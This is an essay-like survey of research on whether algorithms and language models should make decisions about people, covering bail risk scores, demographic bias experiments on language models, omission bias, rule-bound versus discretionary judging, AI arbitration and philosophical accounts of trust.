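Which measure of fairness matters more depends on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives them the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. The gap between two groups' average sentences is the difference between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the difference in how often each group gets the label. If the minimum is one year and the maximum three, false positive rates of 30% and 13% mean that people who would not reoffend serve about four months longer on average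 in one group than in the other. Those serving longer have a serious complaint even if the label is equally reliable for both groups. But courts and probation services also use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive may do little harm there, and it matters more that a given score corresponds to the same risk for everyone.

This argument assumes the base rates are accurate, and they may not be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, point out that researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Many crimes are never recorded, and what is recorded depends partly on police resources. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a score can predict arrest equally well for both and still overstate how much crime the first group commits.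 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on the police, such as whether a defendant appeared in court.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe an earlier review of 11 studies, which found that pretrial risk scores predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. This suggests that a given score means roughly the same thing for each group, but they note that a comparison of error rates might have come out differently.

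### The bail study

In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) looked mainly at whether defendants turned up in court, and is still the best evidence that a machine could make better decisions about people than judges do. Its algorithm makes predictions from past cases by building many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

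To test the algorithm, researchers have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved on bail. Comparing them with released defendants of the same age, charge and record may be misleading. A judge may have jailed someone because of a gang tattoo that isn't in the data, and that defendant may have been more dangerous than the released defendants with the same recorded details. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

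The courts in the study assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The remaining 80 were in fact released, so court records show how many of them missed court, and nobody has to guess. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

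This works only for people whom some judge was willing to release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions. They counted mostly failures to appear in court as "crime". By their estimates, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%.

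These results are strong evidence that the judges made avoidable mistakes. They are weaker evidence on whether error rates are equal across races, because calculating those rates requires knowing how many jailed defendants of each race would have behaved well if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) calls this a fundamental obstacle to measuring discrimination by algorithms and develops statistical tools to get around it in bail cases. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), however, argues that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

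Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where such mistakes occurred would improve on the judges. Whether letting it make all the decisions would also be an improvement depends on how much one minds jailing harmless people compared with releasing dangerous ones. These findings support a much weaker conclusion than Kahneman's advice to replace people whenever possible.

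### Which machine, and which judge

The algorithm in the bail study was also unlike the ones that most courts use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk scores in use today rely on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors. In a 2025 study, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared it with judges who were choosing between release on a signature, a small cash bail and a large one. The assessment made more mistakes overall than the judges and had a higher false positive rate, so following it would have meant needlessly demanding cash from more people.

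Taken alone, the bail study suggests that machines beat judges, while the Ben-Michael study suggests the reverse. Risk scores vary in quality, and none is very good. Researchers often test them on random pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, measuring how often the reoffender gets the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found rates from 64% to 73%.

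Human performance in these comparisons varies too. In some experiments, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But in the best-known such experiment, participants learned after each guess whether they were right, which judges don't. People without this feedback did considerably worse.

Judges do have prejudices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments and court records in which judges treated people outside their own group more harshly, or women more leniently. In Virginia, a sentencing tool recommended which offenders could avoid prison. When judges departed from its advice, black offenders tended to get longer sentences.

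Judges also differ in how well they use information the algorithm doesn't have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it. In later work on 62 judges, the researchers collected extra details from case reports to see how the successful minority differed. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that some judges have useful knowledge while most would do better to follow the algorithm. Applying a rule that everyone should defer to whoever errs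 less would therefore require comparing the algorithm with each judge individually.

### Changing one word in the file

None of this evidence concerns language models, which nobody has tested against judges on bail outcomes in this way. Researchers usually test them for the effect of group membership, because they can do that without knowing the right answer. They give a model the same description twice, changing only the person's sex, religion or age, and compare the decisions.

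Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, used this method on five models from OpenAI and Google. In five scenarios, the models decided how much to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a charity founder, how long to leave children with a babysitter, how many days to spend on a trip with a guide, and how far to trust a senior manager. The people they judged varied in competence, kindness and integrity (each high or low), age (20, 40 or 60), gender (male or female) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), giving 144 combinations per scenario. Each model judged each combination 12 times, for a total of 43,200 simulated decisions. About 1,000 people recruited online answered the same questions, roughly 200 for each scenario.

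The largest demographic effects were on money. The table shows how many dollars each characteristic added to or took off the loan, after adjusting for how competent, kind and honest the models or people thought the borrower was.

| Borrower | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man rather than woman | +5,415 | +2,676 | +7,302 | −4,270* |
| Aged 60 rather than 20 | +23,155 | +16,626 | +34,683 | −4,174* |
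| Muslim rather than Christian | −6,156 | −4,955 | −554* | +3,746* |
| Jewish rather than Christian | +3,017* | +1,749 | +13,860 | +4,518* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

An extra point of competence on a five-point scale raised the amount GPT-5 lent by $16,524, and being 60 instead of 20 raised it by more. A model might infer that an older borrower has more savings or experience, and the test can't distinguish that from prejudice. But GPT-5 also lent Muslims $6,156 less than Christians, and it is harder to think of a good reason for that. If several banks relied on GPT-5, Muslim applicants could meet the same penalty at all of them.

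Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people. Their evidence is better for "more systematic" than for "stronger". None of the human effects in the table is statistically significant, but the human sample was less than an eighth the size of each model's, and people's answers varied more. People favored women by an estimated $4,270, nearly as much as GPT-5 favored men. In the donation scenario, people gave 60-year-olds an estimated $1,041 more than 20-year-olds, while GPT-5 gave them only $107 more. Both human estimates could be due to chance, but an experiment with 200 people can't show that people are nearly unbiased. The participants also weren't loan officers, who have training, rules and a supervisor.

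The effects also depended on the task. Almost none of the models showed any demographic bias in the manager scenario, and there was little in the babysitter scenario. A firm that tested a model on staff appraisals and found no bias would have learned little about whether the model would be biased in setting salaries.

Rozado (2026) tested something closer to Ruth's decision in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He asked 20 models to choose between two candidates for a promotion, a university place, a loan or another benefit, then swapped the candidates' sexes and asked again. Most models chose women slightly more often than men. When the choice was whom to lay off, evict or blame for a failed project, they treated the sexes about equally. Ethnicity made no significant difference for most models, though pooling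 all the decisions revealed an extremely small effect.

So a model might favour Farida if Ruth asks it to choose between her and Owen, even though similar models lent women less money. Both results can hold because choosing between two people is a different task from naming a sum for one. Rozado describes an earlier experiment in which models preferred women's résumés when comparing two at a time but came close to treating the sexes equally when rating each résumé alone. Ruth could therefore reduce the bias by asking for separate ratings. Rozado also found that most models tended to prefer the candidate presented first when the outcome was a benefit, so a careless tester could mistake a preference for the first candidate for a preference for one sex.

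### Chinese court judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to legal cases in *LLMs on Trial*. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions. They left out combinations in which a detail could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

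Hu and colleagues measured three kinds of unfairness. Inconsistency is how often the model's sentence changes when a detail such as the defendant's sex changes. Bias is a change that leans in one direction across many cases, such as longer sentences for men. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. To show how bias and imbalanced inaccuracy differ, they imagine a model that gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence was 150 for both. The model is heavily biased but equally inaccurate for men and women, since it is off by 50 months for each.

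All three problems were common across the models, and the biases were strongest for demographic details. Bias did not differ significantly with a model's size, release date or country of origin, which gives little reason to expect newer models to be fairer without special effort.

Hu and colleagues also found that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased. Perhaps models that matched past human decisions more closely also reproduced more of their bias, as might have happened with Google's promotion formula. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, which is a problem for the argument that machine judgment reduces both noise and bias. But these are only correlations among 16 models, and they don't show whether human judges are more or less biased than the models, because the judges' sentences served as the standard.

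### A preference for doing nothing

Bias can also affect everyone. People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adviser who would let surgery go ahead if it were already scheduled but would not arrange it if it weren't. The patient is equally ill in both cases, so at least one recommendation must be wrong.

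Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models had a stronger omission bias than people. Lee and colleagues point out that this study used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a small set of models, so they built a larger test of 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether you would tell him to do it, and the other says he is about to do it and asks whether you would stop him. Somebody who has decided whether the deer should live or die answers yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no to both has avoided acting, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

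Across eight models, the share of pairs with two noes ranged from 6% to 55%. Random answers would give two noes in 25% of pairs and two yeses in another 25%. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, answered no twice in 55% of pairs and yes twice in 1%, which is a strong preference for inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite tendency, with two noes in 6% of pairs and two yeses in 23%. Larger models within the same family did better. These rates come from scenarios chosen because moral philosophies disagree about them. Omission bias averaged about 30% in those scenarios, compared with 17% in a random selection from the wider pool.

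The new test supports the finding that language models often have omission bias, but the claim that they have more of it than people still depends on the earlier 13 pairs. The bias matters for decisions about individuals because many of these decisions have a default outcome if no one acts. A model with this bias could advise against releasing a prisoner who will otherwise stay in jail, and also against detaining the same person if he were already free.

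### Finding bias and correcting it

Inzlicht argued that a machine's bias is easier to repair than a person's. It is surely easier to find. Lerman and Dover could put the same question to a model 12 times with one word changed, whereas a loan officer would notice the repetition and guess what the researchers wanted. In a GlobeNewswire (2026) press release about the study, Dover said AI's biases can be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger." A predictable bias is easier to measure, though it does more harm until someone looks for it.

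Correcting bias is harder, because hiding a characteristic may not remove its effect. When Rozado removed the field stating each candidate's sex, the preference for women shrank but did not disappear, probably because the names still indicated sex. Removing the ethnicity field did eliminate the tiny effect of ethnicity. Even without names, a personnel file may hint at sex by mentioning a maternity leave, a women's college or a husband. Risk scores in criminal justice leave out race but include age, which correlates with race in American crime data because black defendants tend to be younger.

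Hiding a characteristic from a system can also make it less fair. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women with identical records would reoffend. If the score can't use sex and three quarters of past offenders were men, it will put everyone's risk at 35%. This treats men and women alike but greatly overstates the danger from women, which may keep them in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that ignoring sex can have this effect. Whoever repairs the system has to decide which kind of bias to remove, because Chouldechova's identity means they usually can't remove every kind.

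Users can also ask a language model to be less biased. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warned three models about particular errors. The warnings worked well against the tendency to pick the first option on a list and modestly improved answers to questions that invite stereotypes. But accuracy fell by about 4% on judgment errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by money already spent. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering, though some models then leaned towards acting instead.

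A deeper repair changes the model's internal calculations. A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers. Huang and colleagues compared these numbers for prompts that encouraged an error and prompts that discouraged it, then adjusted them away from the error while the model was answering. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, so most of the bias remained. Llama kept almost all of its general ability, but Qwen's scores on other tests fell by up to 19 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a firm renting a model over the internet doesn't have.

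Rozado recommends hiding sex and ethnicity where possible and also monitoring how each group fares. Monitoring suits a bank that makes thousands of loans a year, but Ruth's firm may fill only one senior post a year, so it would need decades of promotions to detect a modest bias. The firm could instead test the system on thousands of invented candidates, which it can't do with Ruth. This is an advantage for machines, provided that someone at the firm runs the test and has the authority to stop using the system if it fails.

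Some remedies for bias work for people too. The firm could remove names from the files before Ruth reads them and require her to score each candidate separately before comparing them. A fair test would compare a corrected machine with a manager who follows these rules, not with one who reads the files however she likes.

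## Rules, discretion and mercy

The argument for machine judgment assumes that a good decision fits the facts and treats like cases alike. But as the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961), nobody can treat like cases alike without first deciding which similarities matter. Two burglars may have stolen the same amount for very different reasons. A written rule settles in advance whether those reasons count, which makes decisions more consistent, but whoever wrote the rule had to guess what cases would come up.

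Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but some matters vary too much for any general rule to be right in every case. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case. When an unusual one comes up, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle called this equity. In the *Rhetoric* he imagines a law against wounding someone with an iron object. A man who strikes somebody while wearing a ring has technically broken it, but it would be unfair to convict him, since the lawmaker was thinking of weapons.

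Discretion is the authority to depart from a rule when following it would give a bad result. Suppose Ruth's firm refuses promotion to anyone who has had a written warning in the past two years. Farida has one because she missed a deadline while taking an injured colleague to hospital. The rule is meant to keep unreliable people out of senior posts, and Ruth could waive it for Farida without defeating that purpose. She would owe Owen the same waiver if he had done the same thing. This use of discretion, called equity, is therefore compatible with treating like cases alike, but someone has to notice that the rule treats two different cases as the same.

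Mercy is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. Suppose Owen got his warning for turning up drunk, and Ruth overlooks it because his marriage had just ended. The rule was written for this sort of conduct, so she is sparing him something he deserves rather than correcting the rule. That is fair to others only if she would pity anyone in his position, and people rarely sympathise so evenly, as the racial gap in Virginia's sentences suggests. Ruth needs discretion to protect Farida from a clumsy rule, but she can also use it to favour her friends.

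### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge read one of four versions, in which the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed a precedent or went against it. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the appeal, which depended on one point of law. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the character. Bownds (2017), in *Decision-making*, reports that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's characteristics had a large effect.

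Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the same case and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. GPT-4o followed the precedent closely, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Law students had behaved in much the same way in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, one who applies the law as written and ignores everything else.

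The 31 judges were split among four versions, about eight to each, so the experiment could detect only large effects. Spamann and Kloehn also describe their precedent as weak. A judge who gave it little weight may have been reading the law sensibly, and GPT-4o did not obviously do better by following it closely. The effect of sympathy on the judges is harder to defend, even as equity in Aristotle's sense, because a lawmaker who wanted a defendant's character to count would normally let it affect the sentence, not a point of law.

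### A car accident

The second experiment varied how much freedom the law gave judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a lawsuit over a car accident. Some judges were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others were told to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which instead has a standard, a looser instruction to apply the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. The experiment also varied the facts about Kansas and Nebraska and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

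This time sympathy had no detectable effect, but the law also had surprisingly little effect. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that judges followed it about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI* by the same researchers, gave the same case to GPT-5. Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that the model was right 100% of the time. According to reports of the study, the judges were right 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

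The contrast between 100% and 52% depends on what counts as an error. *Silicon Formalism* follows the original experiment in counting any departure from the law, but concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Some of the "errors" in South Dakota may therefore have been legitimate judgments. The Wyoming figure is a fairer test, and it still means that nearly one judge in four departed from a clear rule.

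GPT-5's perfect score also covers only one narrow legal problem. That problem had been in print for years before the model's release, so the model may have been trained on it. Federal judges also normally have law clerks to research such questions. The result is good evidence that a current model can apply a technical rule more reliably than a busy judge working alone, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a case in which the rule leads to a bad outcome.

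### Law against justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments using short invented cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice to the people involved. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions.

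Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the law. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

These results cast some doubt on Amodei's hope that AI could make broad, fuzzy judgments in a repeatable way. The models' judgments were much less noisy than people's, but this seems to be partly because the models dropped one of the two considerations they were supposed to weigh. Which one they dropped depended on the instruction. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote the prompt would therefore be exercising discretion once for all cases, without having seen any of them.

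The models also became less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to predict what a judge would decide, instead of deciding the case themselves. So they apparently have some information about how judges bend rules but don't use it when asked to judge. Eric Posner, the Chicago law professor who co-wrote *Judge AI*, offered a possible explanation in a lecture on 16 April 2026. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present a decision as following from the rules, whatever the judge's actual reasons were. A model trained on these opinions would learn more about how judges justify decisions than about how they reach them.

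AI can also be rigid outside the courtroom. *AI and the Law*, a Bar-Ilan University page on Katz's research, describes experiments on contracts in which one side runs into hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally correct.

The three models Katz and Zamir studied date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at weighing rules against reasons to depart from them. The limited evidence on newer models comes from the car-accident case and suggests they follow rules more strictly. But that case contained no strong reason to depart from the rule, so it can't show how well they weigh such reasons.

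### Mistakes or judgment

The judges' departures from the law may be mistakes that machines would avoid, or they may be the judgment we appoint judges to exercise. A Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

Posner leans towards seeing wisdom in them. He observed in his lecture that law students are as rigid as the models, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but this could be because students are inexperienced, judge witnesses poorly or don't know enough law, rather than because they respect precedent. However, Posner acknowledged that some of the judges had simply got facts or law wrong in the car-accident case.

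Researchers could separate the two kinds of departure by pointing out the rule to each judge and asking whether she wants to change her decision. A judge who had misread the rule would presumably correct herself, while one who thought it gave an unjust result would stand by her decision and say why. Researchers could also check whether different judges depart from the rule in the same cases. If they do, that would suggest that something in those cases called for an exception, while scattered departures would look more like noise.

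An early abstract of Klerman and Spamann's (2021) car-accident study, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, mentions the unexpected finding that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Careless mistakes should not favour the injured party so often, so at least some of these judges probably disliked the cap. Sympathy for a particular victim doesn't explain the awards, since it made no detectable difference.

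But a deliberate departure isn't necessarily equity. Legislators who cap damages know that some badly injured people will receive less than they lost. A judge who ignores the cap in an ordinary case is overruling the legislators rather than doing what they would have done if they had been there. Aristotle's test would therefore justify far fewer of the judges' departures than a general preference for humane judges would.

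Supporters of strict machine judgment can also argue that legislatures should change bad laws, and are more likely to do so if judges stop quietly softening the results. This reply is strong when a law is bad in general, as critics think damages caps are. It is weaker against Aristotle's point that any new law will also be general and will produce the wrong result in some case nobody foresaw. Meanwhile, the person in court has to live with the result. How strict one wants judgment to be therefore depends partly on how often rules produce wrong results and partly on whether one fears rigid laws or wilful judges more. Posner and Saran similarly conclude in *Judge AI* that whether the model is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on centuries-old disputes about law.

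### Whether machines can have reasons

Solove and Matsumi believe that comparing human and machine error is misconceived because machines decide differently from people. In university admissions, for example, good admissions officers want some consistency, but they also want to make exceptions for unusual applicants and admit a varied class. Solove and Matsumi argue that a machine has difficulty doing all this because it is being told to be inconsistent. They also cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions carry information about what matters, so a decider without emotions may miss something. And they think some questions, such as how long a criminal sentence should be, may have no correct answer against which to measure error.

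Solove and Matsumi wrote with older scoring systems partly in mind, whereas a language model can read an applicant's whole life story. Katz and Zamir's later results still support them on one point, because the models read the facts that made a rule unjust and mostly disregarded them. The war-crimes appeal is a reason for caution about the point on emotion, because what the judges learned about the defendant through emotion seems to have been irrelevant to the question before them.

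Their defence of inconsistency is less convincing. They suggest that varied decisions may reflect a society's own ambivalence, but that does little for a defendant who happens to get a severe judge. Solove and Matsumi argue more convincingly that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias, since the same people don't always lose.

Afrouzi makes a more radical objection in the 2024 article *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI could predict, word for word, what a good human judge would write, but claims that it still should not be a judge.

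Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that knows every text ever written and can work out from patterns in them exactly what a court's next ruling will say. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The ruling contains a fine legal argument, just like a human judge's, but the monster ruled as it did because certain patterns of words tend to follow others, not because of the argument. This explains the ruling without giving Tom any reason why he ought to pay. Afrouzi thinks a court's decision must rest on reasons why someone ought to comply, even if they turn out to be bad ones. He adds that all AI of the present type, however advanced, has the same problem because it works from correlations.

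He accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because a forecast only needs to be right. He argues that a judge's decision is different, partly because many hard cases have no right answer. In those cases, the outcome is acceptable only because a fair process produced it, and the process is fair partly because somebody decided based on reasons.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had already defended the opposite view. As Afrouzi presents it, an AI judge need only give persuasive arguments for its decision, even if those arguments didn't cause it. People often read judgments this way, assessing the argument rather than the judge's thought process. Afrouzi answers that if a justification added afterwards were enough, a court could decide cases by the positions of the planets and hire a clever lawyer to write the justifications. A human judge could properly reconsider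 every case, but that would make the AI's decision redundant.

Human judges may also reach a verdict on instinct and then look for law to support it, as the legal realists argued a century ago. A judge swayed by sympathy in the war-crimes appeal would be unlikely to write that down. Posner considers it a serious obstacle to AI judges that their stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions, but his own remarks about the official story imply that the same is true of many human judges.

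Afrouzi gives two answers to the objection that human judges don't decide for reasons either. First, he says, if they never did, that would be a problem for human courts too, and not an argument for AI ones. Second, he denies that judges in general decide this way, because people can and do reason consciously about what is right, even if they sometimes deceive themselves. He admits that juries are a harder problem for his view because they give no reasons.

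Katz and Zamir's experiments happen to provide some evidence for his second answer. Requiring reasons changed people's decisions but hardly changed the models'. If people always decided first and found their reasons afterwards, having to state them should have made no difference. Some participants may have switched to whatever was easiest to defend, but even then the need for a reason affected their decisions.

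The weakest part of Afrouzi's case is the inference that a program that works by correlation cannot decide for reasons. Brains work by the firing of neurons, which is no more a legal argument than a pattern of words is. Afrouzi replies that human reasoning cannot be reduced to neurons, while a program can be reduced to its circuits, but many philosophers would reject that contrast. Suttle and Lillis's trials also suggest that the substance of an argument has some effect on what models decide. Afrouzi has shown that perfectly predicting a judge's words would not by itself amount to judging, but he hasn't shown that computers can never do more than predict.

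### Courts and arbitrators

Judges already use these models for limited purposes. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit consulted one about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, because he wanted evidence of how ordinary people use the word. Kieffaber (2025) compares the effect on lawyers to that of the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, Newsom does not think judges should ask ChatGPT to answer the question the case presents.

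Private arbitration, in which the two sides of a dispute agree to let someone other than a court decide it, has gone further. The American Arbitration Association, together with its international arm, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both sides must choose it (Troutman Pepper Locke, *The AI Arbitrator*); otherwise the case goes to a human arbitrator.

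The parties upload their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties can correct the summary. Mayer Brown (2025) connects this step with a common complaint that judges and arbitrators haven't understood the case. The system then assesses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's equivalent of a judgment. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. The arbitrator remains responsible for the result, so the system makes the decision only in the sense that it writes the first version.

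The developers of the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Aceris Law. Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* raises the question of which cases those were and who won them. If past arbitrators tended to favour contractors over their customers, for example, the system might do the same. The awards are also official stories in Posner's sense. They record how arbitrators justified their decisions, and may not show where an arbitrator quietly made an allowance for somebody.

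Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, an undated client alert, describes the service as still limited to low-value cases without live witnesses or complex issues, with plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims within the year. The present limits are sensible because small disputes over documents raise fewer of the unexpected problems that rules handle badly, and the parties may care more about a quick, cheap answer than a perfect one. Afrouzi would object that courts are slow and expensive because governments underfund them, so people should not have to choose between an AI and a long wait. That may be right, but a builder who is owed money this month can't wait for governments to fund the courts better.

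Aristotle thought people should prefer arbitration to court because an arbitrator looks to equity and a judge to the law. If the AI arbitrator is as strict about contracts as GPT-4o was in Katz's experiments, it will draft awards that enforce the terms even against a builder whose site has flooded. The human reviewer will then have to make any allowance for the flood, starting from a finished draft that includes none.

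## Trust, reliance and deference

Relying on something, trusting it and deferring to it are different. A driver relies on a bridge, but she doesn't trust it the way she trusts her sister. She can also trust her sister without letting her sister choose whom she marries. If a system makes fewer mistakes than people at some kind of decision, proponents of machine judgment conclude that it deserves more trust and that people should defer to it, but these are separate conclusions.

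### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance by asking how we could fairly feel if things went wrong. The test comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. According to Baier, they relied on his habits, whereas trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. For example, a customer who hears that somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may keep buying there because she expects new security guards to scare off the poisoner.

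Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignored the milder half of the phrase. "Let down" suits everyday decisions better. If Ruth skims Farida's file and promotes Owen, "betrayal" may be too strong, but Farida can fairly say that Ruth let her down. If a formula ranks Farida too low, she has a complaint against whoever chose or built it, but hardly against the formula.

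Relying on someone's goodwill is a poor definition of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Trust doesn't always need goodwill either, since a patient may trust a surgeon simply to be professional. Holton proposed in 1994 that we trust someone when we rely on them while treating them as a responsible person, and are ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Karen Jones first defended a version of Baier's view, but later argued that a trustworthy person treats the fact that somebody is counting on her as a reason to come through.

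Katherine Hawley objected in 2014 that we can treat people as responsible and rely on them without trusting them. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook every night, but would have no right to feel betrayed when she doesn't, because she never committed to it. In her view, trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her example of someone who has got used to eating a colleague's food at lunchtime, which is only reliance. But if the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch, the colleague may have made a commitment, and turning up with nothing would call for an apology.

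In Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley, which the Stanford entry also describes, an enlisted sailor was struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats. He trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. He had trusted them to see that the rule made no sense that day. Katz and Zamir's language models rarely showed that kind of discretion. So we sometimes trust people to break a rule for us, and a low rate of rule-breaking is no evidence that they will.

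### Whether anyone can trust a machine

A statistical score fails all these tests. It has no goodwill or commitments, nobody holds it responsible, and it can't treat Farida's hopes as a reason for anything. Some philosophers therefore think it is confused to talk of trusting AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes the slogan "people trust people, not technology", from a 2000 article, and a later description of trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". A language model is a slightly harder case because it can write that it is committed to being fair. But if it then decides unfairly, nobody can hold it to that statement as Farida could hold Ruth to a promise.

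Psychologists avoid the problem by defining trust differently, most often as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what another party does. By this definition, a patient who lets software read her scan trusts the software. People also seem to talk this way. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". But the definition also implies that a driver trusts a bridge, because he is willing to be vulnerable to it. Though sensible for studying what people do, the definition can't save the argument for machine judgment, because it leaves out what made trust more than reliance.

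C. Thi Nguyen offers a better reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He thinks there is a second kind of trust, which we can have in objects as well as people. We trust something in this sense when we don't question whether it will work. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope, and so can concentrate on the climb. A nervous beginner relies on the same rope just as heavily but doesn't yet trust it. Someone who trusts in this way is disposed to accept that the thing will do its job and to dismiss doubts about it unless they are serious. Because people have limited attention, they need to settle some questions like this to get anything done.

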